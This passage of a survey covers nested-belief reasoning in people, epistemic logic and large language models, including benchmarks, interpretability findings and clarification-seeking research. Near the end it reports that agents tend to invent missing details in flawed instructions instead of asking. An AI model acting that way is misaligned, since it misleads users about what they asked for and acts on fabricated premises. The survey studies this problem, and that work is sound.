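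O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues (2015), in *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks*, found serious faults in that test. Of its 50 questions about thoughts, 7 had no answer in the story, and 13 joined several shallow beliefs with "and" or "but" instead of nesting them. They filmed four new stories, each in an acted and a narrated version, and asked 66 students which of two short clips fitted the story. The students chose correctly about 90% of the time, with no reliable drop even at level seven, although they became less confident.

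Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, argue that people can often answer questions about nested mental states correctly without following the whole chain. One true-or-false question from an earlier study has nine levels, beginning with Frank realising that Betty wanted Brian to think something. The right answer is "false", but 14 of the 16 ways to follow only part of the chain, from one end or the other, also give "false". More than half of the questions in that study and in O'Grady and colleagues' had problems of this kind.

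Wilson and colleagues wrote new stories in which most of these shortcuts lead to different answers. In one, a child's drawing keeps moving around the house and garden, and each family member has a different idea of where it is. Participants had to say where Peter thinks that Mary thinks that Mum thinks that Dad thinks that Gran thinks it is. Someone who considered only Gran's belief would choose Mum's study, while someone who considered only Dad's belief about Gran's belief would choose the kitchen. The stories stayed on screen. Each question had seven possible answers, so guessing would be right 14% of the time.

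| Level-five questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Older stories | 80% |
| New stories, first study | 17% |
| New stories, second study | 15% |
| New stories, second study, with help and a £10 bonus for getting everything right | 45% |

Each study recruited about 75 people. The help was encouragement, a practice story and a series of easier questions that built up to level five. Even so, most participants got both stories right only at levels one and two. The second study can't separate the effect of the help from that of the money, though a smaller bonus had no clear effect in the first.

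The new stories are also harder because they have more characters and one is much longer. Even so, the drop from 80% to 17% is strong evidence that the older scores were too high. The drop doesn't settle how people understand each other in conversation, because Wilson and colleagues deliberately made the levels disagree, as they do when someone is keeping a secret. When H makes a plain request, all the levels agree, and R can derive the deeper ones from the shallower ones.

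People can also get the results of deep reasoning by repeating shallow reasoning. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a game where each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone carried the reasoning all the way through, they would pick 0. In a single round most people pick between 20 and 35, which fits about two steps of reasoning. Over many rounds their choices move towards 0, because players start each round from the result of the last.

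### What depth costs a computer

With two agents and two attitudes, each position in a string of operators has four options: B_R, I_R, B_H and I_H, so there are 4^k strings of depth k. If we leave out strings in which the same agent appears twice in a row, as Eva mostly does, each position after the first has only two options, so 4 × 2^(k−1) strings remain.

| Depth | All strings | Agents alternate | Agents alternate, starting with B_R |
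|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 256 | 32 | 8 |
| 7 | 16,384 | 256 | 64 |

R can put each string in front of any proposition, so storing all the resulting formulas soon becomes impractical. But R doesn't have to store them all, and the number of strings doesn't measure how hard it is to reason with them.

A better measure is the difficulty of satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any possible-worlds model makes a given formula true. R can use it to test whether q follows from R's premises, which it does if no model makes the premises true and q false. The table gives the worst-case difficulty in KD45, the standard logic of belief. Halpern and Moses (1992) presented most of these results in *A Guide to Completeness and Complexity for Modal Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, and Halpern added the one for limited depth in 1995.

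| Formulas | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| One agent | NP-complete |
| Several agents, depth below a fixed limit | NP-complete |
| Several agents, any depth | PSPACE-complete |
| Several agents, with common belief | EXPTIME-complete |

NP-complete problems are as hard as satisfiability in ordinary logic without quantifiers, which modern programs often solve quickly. PSPACE-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones, though they need only a moderate amount of memory. EXPTIME-complete problems are certain to take exponential time in the worst case.

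A depth limit helps by keeping the models small. If a formula with n symbols and depth k is true in some model, it is also true in a model with at most roughly n^k worlds. For a fixed k, this limit grows much more slowly than an exponential as n increases. It can still be large, since 50 symbols and a depth of four allow about six million worlds.

Checking a formula in a model R already has is much easier. R follows the arrows, and each further operator adds only one more pass through the model. But the model can grow as events happen. Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018) studied this in *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*. Given a model and a series of events, their task is to decide whether a formula about someone's beliefs is true afterwards.

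This task is PSPACE-complete. Limiting the formula's depth doesn't make it tractable, but limiting both the number of events and the number of ways each could have happened does. Suppose R starts with four worlds and ten events follow, each of which could have happened in three ways as far as somebody knows. R may end up with 4 × 3^10 = 236,196 worlds, even if it only needs to check whether H believes the window is open. So depth alone doesn't make the task hard for a computer, though it does make Wilson and colleagues' questions hard for people.

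Planning is harder, because R has to choose the events as well as work out their results. Bolander and Andersen (2011) proved in *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems* that the general problem is undecidable with several agents, which means no program can always tell whether some series of actions would bring about a given state of belief. Actions can keep adding worlds, so the search may never run out of new models to try.

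### Restricting what R can say about beliefs

Designers can avoid these results by giving R a less expressive language. *Planning over Multi-Agent Epistemic States* (Muise, Belle and colleagues, 2015) allows only formulas that consist of a single fact preceded by belief operators and "not", up to a fixed depth. It allows B_R B_H open and B_R not B_H closed, but no formula containing "or". The program replaces each formula with a single symbol and gives the problem to an ordinary planner, which needs no special method for handling belief.

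The program must add the connections between the symbols itself. Suppose R closes the window, and the designer has stated that anyone in the room will notice. The program adds that if H is in the room, she comes to believe that the window is closed and stops believing that it is open. It also adds what R comes to believe about her, down to the depth limit. If nested beliefs alternate between two agents and the limit is three, each fact needs only 29 symbols, because a formula and its negation can share one.

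The ban on "or" seriously limits the language for dialogue. R asks H whether the door is locked because R believes she knows the answer. She knows the answer if (B_H locked) or (B_H not-locked) is true. The restricted language can't express this condition, and the same group later added "knowing whether" as a separate operator. The language also has no operator for intention, though a designer could again treat "H wants the window closed" as a fact.

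Lorini's approach stores a list of formulas for each agent, called a belief base, instead of a set of worlds. The formulas on the list are the agent's explicit beliefs, and they can mention what is on other agents' lists. An agent implicitly believes whatever is true in every state that fits her list. R can therefore work out the arrows from the lists when it needs them, instead of storing a large model.

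H's explicit beliefs needn't include their consequences, as in the syntactic approach to logical omniscience. R can therefore still represent her when she hears the radiator running and says "Close the window."

Satisfiability in the full logic is still PSPACE-complete. *A Simple Framework for Cognitive Planning* (Fernandez Davila, Longin, Lorini and colleagues, 2021) describes an easier part of it, in which the machine has implicit beliefs but the human has only explicit ones. "H explicitly believes p" then behaves much like a plain fact, so satisfiability is in NP, and a program can check it with a standard solver for propositional logic.

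They use this to plan persuasive speech acts. The machine searches for a series of statements that would lead someone to believe or intend something, such as taking up a sport that suits her. R could plan in the same way to tell H that rain is forecast, so that she will want the window closed.

But if R tells H that the heating is on, R can't predict that she will realise the window must be closed unless a designer has added a rule saying that she makes this inference.

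## Nested mental states in large language models

A large language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and its answers about other minds come from that training and any later tuning. It contains no list of formulas like B_R B_H open, but it might still keep track of who believes what in some other form. Researchers mostly test for this by giving models stories and asking what the characters think.

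*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most favourable results. The researchers wrote seven new stories, so that no model could have seen them in training, and 140 true-or-false statements, half about mental states and half about plain facts. The mental-state statements go up to sixth order, counting the reader's own belief as one level. The researchers tested five models in 2023 and early 2024 and collected 29,259 responses from people in Britain, who each judged one statement.

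| Order | GPT-4 correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 96% |
| 3 | 95% | 93% |
| 4 | 73% | 82% |
| 5 | 82% | 98% |
| 6 | 93% | 82% |
| All | 89% | 90% |

GPT-4's lead over humans at order six was not statistically significant, but its deficit at order five was. The human column shows the share of statements that the majority judged correctly, so a typical individual would probably score lower.

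### Counting events instead of operators

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tests are often easier than they look. Its example is "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four watched somebody move the cake and saw each other watching, the answer is where the cake is, and it can be found without tracking each person's beliefs separately.

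They therefore define a question's effective order. They split the question into prefixes, such as where Amy thinks the cake is and where Amy thinks Ben thinks it is, and find the latest event that settles the answer to each. The effective order is the number of different events they find. When all four watched the last move together, that one event settles every prefix, so the effective order is one.

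Now suppose that they leave the room one at a time, and the cake moves after each departure.

| Event | Who sees it | Which prefix it settles |
|---|---|---|
| The cake goes into the fridge, then Dan leaves | All four | Amy, Ben, Carol, Dan |
| It goes into the cupboard, then Carol leaves | Amy, Ben and Carol | Amy, Ben, Carol |
| It goes onto the table, then Ben leaves | Amy and Ben | Amy, Ben |
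| It goes into the oven | Amy | Amy |

The answer to the same question is now the fridge, and its effective order is four. You and colleagues say that a question has full effective order when each prefix needs its own event. They checked the most deeply nested questions in three existing benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Nested characters | Average effective order | Questions with full effective order |
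|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

Only 3 of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions need four distinct events. Usually two characters saw the same event, or nothing happened to the object between the times they looked. In 85% of the fourth-order questions, the right answer is also the object's actual location or the answer to a shorter question that keeps only the first one, two or three characters in the chain.

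Street and colleagues' statements have the same weakness. Using a language model to mark the events in the statements, You and colleagues found that those at the sixth level had an average effective order of 2. No statement above the third level had full effective order. Some stories state the nested belief outright. GPT-4's score of 93% and the human score of 82% are therefore poor evidence that either can follow six levels.

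Full effective order doesn't rule out every shortcut, as You and colleagues acknowledge. In the cake story, Dan himself thinks the cake is in the fridge, so someone who ignored Amy, Ben and Carol would still answer correctly.

### Scores on harder questions

The same researchers built HopToM, a benchmark of 1,000 questions that all have full effective order. The stories include secret watchers, people who are present but not paying attention, and news that arrives late. Models have to name the answer instead of choosing from a list. In September 2026, the researchers tested four leading models, at first asking for answers without reasoning. They also tried step-by-step prompting on the half of the questions about prose stories, and then switched on the models' extended thinking.

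| Correct answers (%) | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Average of the four | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| Average, step by step | 90.3 | 62.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
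| Average, extended thinking | – | – | – | 60.5 | 57.9 |
| People | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

These orders count only the characters, so a fourth-order question tests for a belief of depth five. Scores already fall sharply at second order, the level R needs to work out what H thinks R believes.

Extended thinking roughly triples the average fourth-order score, so the low scores under direct prompting mostly reflect how models perform when they can't reason before answering. Those scores still matter for a robot that has to reply immediately.

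The answer format also affects scores. When the researchers offered seven options for each question on the prose stories, including easier questions added as controls, Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 34.0% to 92.4%, GPT-6 Sol hardly changed, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got worse. Claude's low open-ended score probably understates what it can work out. You et al. point out that options can give clues and allow elimination, but the wrong options were other places from the same story, and the other models were given them too, so elimination is unlikely to explain a gain of 58 points.

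The human figures come from a pilot with 20 people and three stories, which the participants couldn't reread while answering, so some of their errors must be failures of memory. But people also did badly at the fifth level in Wilson and colleagues' study, where the stories stayed on screen, so deep nesting is surely hard for people too. Even so, the pilot can't show that models with extended thinking handle deep nesting better than people who can reread the stories.

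### Letting a program do the nesting

You and colleagues also propose a method called HopTrace, which splits the work. A language model reads the story once and writes a record of each event that changed anyone's beliefs. A small program then answers the nested questions from these records. For the second-order story in which Sally peeks through the keyhole, the records would be roughly these:

| Record | Where the marble goes | Who saw it |
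|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basket | Sally and Anne, together |
| 2 | Box | Anne, with Sally watching unnoticed |

To find where Anne thinks Sally thinks the marble is, the program searches backwards from the latest record. It skips record 2 because Anne doesn't know that Sally saw the move, and uses record 1, which gives the basket. It can use record 2 to find where Sally thinks Anne thinks the marble is, so that answer is the box. A program that only looked up what Sally believes would return "box" for both questions. Replacing the search with lookups of that kind lowered average accuracy by 39.9 points.

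Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Perspective*, take a different route with a method called RecToM. It first builds Anne's version of the story, leaving out whatever she didn't see. From that version it builds Sally's, and then it asks where the marble is. Every nested question thus becomes a plain question about the last version built. TimeToM, an earlier method, gives each character a timeline of beliefs. You and colleagues compared all three on HopToM's prose stories, using the same four models:

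| Average correct (%) | 2nd order | 4th order | 5th order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | 62.0 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| TimeToM | 67.5 | 48.3 | 42.5 |
| RecToM | 64.8 | 45.0 | 41.3 |
| HopTrace | 67.0 | 70.3 | 81.0 |

HopTrace also used 20 to 39 times fewer tokens (pieces of text) than the other two methods, because it reuses one set of records for every question about a story. But it has no advantage at second order, and people rarely need higher orders in ordinary conversation.

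Its remaining errors seem to come from the records. On a sample of 90 questions, it scored 73.1% with the model's records and 100% with correct ones. Eva can fail in a similar way if its parser misreads H.

RecToM's results show how much the choice of test matters. Lei and colleagues report 100% on Hi-ToM with two models and 98.5% with Gemini 3 Flash, but You and colleagues measured only 67.5% with the same Gemini model. One reason may be that 138 of Hi-ToM's 600 questions come in two copies with different official answers, so a consistent method can't get both right. That can't explain the whole gap, and the two groups also used different prompts.

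Lei and colleagues prove that RecToM's beliefs satisfy KD45. The main step is showing that building Anne's version of events from Anne's own version changes nothing, which gives axioms 4 and 5. But each version contains only one course of events, as if every agent considered just one world possible, so RecToM can't represent H being unsure whether R has noticed the window. HopTrace also leaves out uncertainty.

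Dynamic epistemic logic, which updates whole models of possible worlds, can represent such doubts. *MindGames* (Sileo and Lernould, 2023) used it to generate test problems for language models, and *DEL-ToM* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used it for training. *DEL-ToM*'s simulator takes the worlds before an event and pairs each one with every event that could have happened in it. An agent's arrow leads from one pair to another if the agent could distinguish neither the two worlds nor the two events. The simulator can then check a formula such as B_Mary B_John drawer after each sentence of a story.

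Wu and colleagues used the simulator to mark each step in 20,000 chains of reasoning by GPT-4o-mini as right or wrong, and trained a second model to predict the marks. A small model then writes up to 1,024 chains of reasoning about a new story, and the second model's scores determine which answer is chosen. This raised Llama 3.2 3B's score on Hi-ToM from 47.4% to 81.0%. Choosing the most common answer instead didn't help.

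The gain is probably smaller on other material, because the training stories came from Hi-ToM's own generator. The logic also applies only during training. If the checker approves a bad step, nothing corrects it, whereas HopTrace's program follows its rules every time.

### Inside the model

A model's correct answers don't show how it produced them. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, examined the internal workings of three models, mainly Llama 3 70B. In their simplest stories, Bob fills one container with beer, and Carla then fills another with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The correct answer is "coffee" when the question is what Carla believes her container holds, and "unknown" when it is what she believes Bob's holds.

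The researchers found that, while reading, the model tags each character, container and drink as first or second, and stores the tags for Carla and her container alongside the drink. It then answers the question in two steps. It uses those tags to find that the answer is the second drink, then uses "second drink" to retrieve the word "coffee". The researchers call each step a lookback because the model goes back for information it stored earlier.

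Their best evidence comes from copying the model's internal state from a second story into the original. In the second story, Carla comes first and fills her container with tea. The researchers took the state at the end of that text and inserted it at the same point in the original. When they did this in the middle layers of the network, the model answered "beer". Beer is the wrong answer in both stories, but it is the first drink in the original, so the copied state must have represented something like "the first drink". When they did it in the last layers, the model answered "tea", because by then it had retrieved the word itself.

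When the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the model tags that sentence too. Another lookback uses the tag to give Bob access to what Carla knows, though the researchers aren't certain exactly what information it retrieves.

This is strong evidence that the models handle beliefs in these stories systematically. But the stories have only two characters, each question is about one character's belief, and the researchers analysed only stories that the model had answered correctly. The stored link between Carla, her container and the coffee is much like B_Carla coffee, and nothing in the experiment required the nested formula B_Bob B_Carla coffee.

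You and your colleagues examined nested questions in Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B by blocking the models' access to one paragraph at a time. When an answer was correct, blocking the paragraph with the deciding event made it over 100,000 times less probable on average, while blocking the paragraphs that settle shorter prefixes of the question had little effect. Many wrong answers were correct answers to a shorter question, such as what Amy thinks Ben thinks. In over 80% of those cases, the paragraph that settles the shorter question mattered most.

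Information about each character also seemed to travel straight from the name to the answer, not through the other characters. The models may therefore pick an event that seems to fit, without first building Amy's view and then Ben's view inside it. However, the experiments don't rule out nested representations.

### What a good score shows

Street and colleagues take their results as evidence that GPT-4 has some theory of mind beyond superficial statistics, because the stories were new, deeply nested beliefs are probably rare in training text, and changing the prompt had little effect. Other early results also supported this view. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do.

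Sceptics reply that models can learn what such stories look like. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes Tomer Ullman's finding that small changes to familiar tasks made models fail. But the review also reports that many of these errors disappear if the text states the physical consequences of the change, for instance that people can see into a glass box. In those cases, the model misjudged what the character could see, not how seeing leads to believing. Either fault would make R give H the wrong answer, but a designer could fix them differently.

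Street and colleagues note a further disagreement over whether a model need only behave like a person or must also compute the answer as a person does. Lookbacks can't settle this, because nobody has shown that people use anything similar, but they are evidence against the view that models only match surface patterns, at least in simple stories. HopToM is evidence that success on those stories doesn't show a general ability to nest beliefs.

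### From places to intentions

Most of these questions are about where an object is or what a container holds, whereas R has to work out what H means. Two broad collections of tests include some items about meaning, and models do well on those items. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, GPT-4 identified indirect requests at least as well as people did. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 46 kinds of task, and most of the models scored between 80% and 95% on non-literal language. They did far worse at working out what someone else can perceive, with a median of about 20%. That could cause trouble for R, whose beliefs about H depend on what she has seen.

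A model can recognise many indirect requests by their wording. Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, therefore kept the sentence the same and changed what the speaker and listener know. In one example, H asks R, "Can you open the window?" when the handle may be broken.

| Who knows that the handle is broken | How R should take the question | What R should do |
|---|---|---|
| Only R | As a request based on a mistake | Tell H that the window won't open |
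| Only H | As a request | Try to open it |
| Both, but R doesn't know that H knows | As a request | Tell H that the window won't open |
| Both, and R knows that H knows | As a real question | Answer whether it will open despite the handle |

The last row depends on B_R B_H broken. If R has that belief, it can't treat H's question as an ordinary request, because H wouldn't ask for something she thinks R can't do. In another version of the first row, R also gets explicit information about what H believes.

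Lombardi and Lenci ran 200 such simulations, which also covered suggestions, threats and irony. The model had to choose the listener's next action from four options. It often chose wrongly, and explicit information about the other person's beliefs didn't help. They conclude that success on earlier tests may have come from shallow associations.

This is weak evidence about current systems, because it comes only from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The design also tests nested belief less often than it seems to, because only the last row requires R to consider what H believes. In the first three rows, R can choose the right action just from its own beliefs about the handle. Still, the design is worth repeating with newer models, because a model couldn't tell the rows apart by matching stock phrases.

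Models can also recognise a speaker's intention without being able to use it to predict how the conversation continues. In *DialToM*, Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on real conversations from counselling, emotional support and charity fundraising. Most models scored 80% or more when choosing the right description of a speaker's beliefs, desires or intentions. The researchers then hid the conversation, gave the models only the descriptions, and asked which of four continuations fitted. Most models scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing, though Gemini 3 Pro scored about 83%. The task is rather artificial, because R would normally remember what H had just said.

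In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can act on what a partner doesn't know. Two copies of a model each get a profession and must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. For example, one copy might be a baker and the other a surgeon, with the words "bread", "scalpel", "knife" and "time" to choose from.

| What they know | Best word |
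|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | "Knife", which suits both |
| Only the baker knows the other's profession | "Scalpel", since the surgeon can't guess "bread" |
| Neither knows | "Time", which has nothing to do with either |

Both players always know which of these situations they are in. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always coordinated as expected in the first two. Most of the other 13 models, which were smaller, did so in only 20–30% of games when one player was uninformed. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled when neither player was informed, unless it was prompted to think about the other player's knowledge. The models failed mainly because they treated private knowledge as shared. R would make the same mistake if it treated a wish it overheard on the phone as a request. Gemini's lead may be slightly overstated, since it also generated the scenarios.

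### Ambiguous and mistaken instructions

If R can't tell whether H wants the window closed or the heating on, it should usually ask. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models often recognise ambiguity when asked to judge whether a question is ambiguous, but rarely ask for clarification when simply given the question. Background documents made them even less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous.

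A language model can classify a remark as ambiguous without forming a goal to find out what the speaker meant, whereas Eva forms that goal when it doubts its guess.

Guessing may do more harm when a model can act. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews several tests of whether agents guess instead of asking. In one, instructions for using software tools had missing details, unclear references or factual errors, and the agents tended to invent the missing details rather than ask. In another, ten models asked too rarely, and this got worse as conversations went on.

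Telling a model to ask more is not enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to be useful. They trained a model with two rewards. One depends on whether the query really was ambiguous, so the model learns when to ask. The other compares how probable the correct answer is with and without the user's reply:

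value of a question = log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

Under this measure, "What do you mean?" scores low if H just repeats that she is cold. "Shall I close the window, or turn up the heating?" scores higher because almost any reply makes clear what she wants. Their 7-billion-parameter model did better than larger ones on three benchmarks.

The measure leaves out how much a question annoys the user. *LHAW* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks with incomplete instructions, comes closer to accounting for this by measuring the improvement per question asked. It also varies how disruptive the agent thinks a question is. R needs to weigh a question's benefit against the annoyance in a similar way if H is on the phone and the window is easy to reopen.

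An instruction can be clear but mistaken. If H says "Close the window" when R has already closed it, her command is unambiguous, so a reward for spotting ambiguity gives R no reason to correct her.
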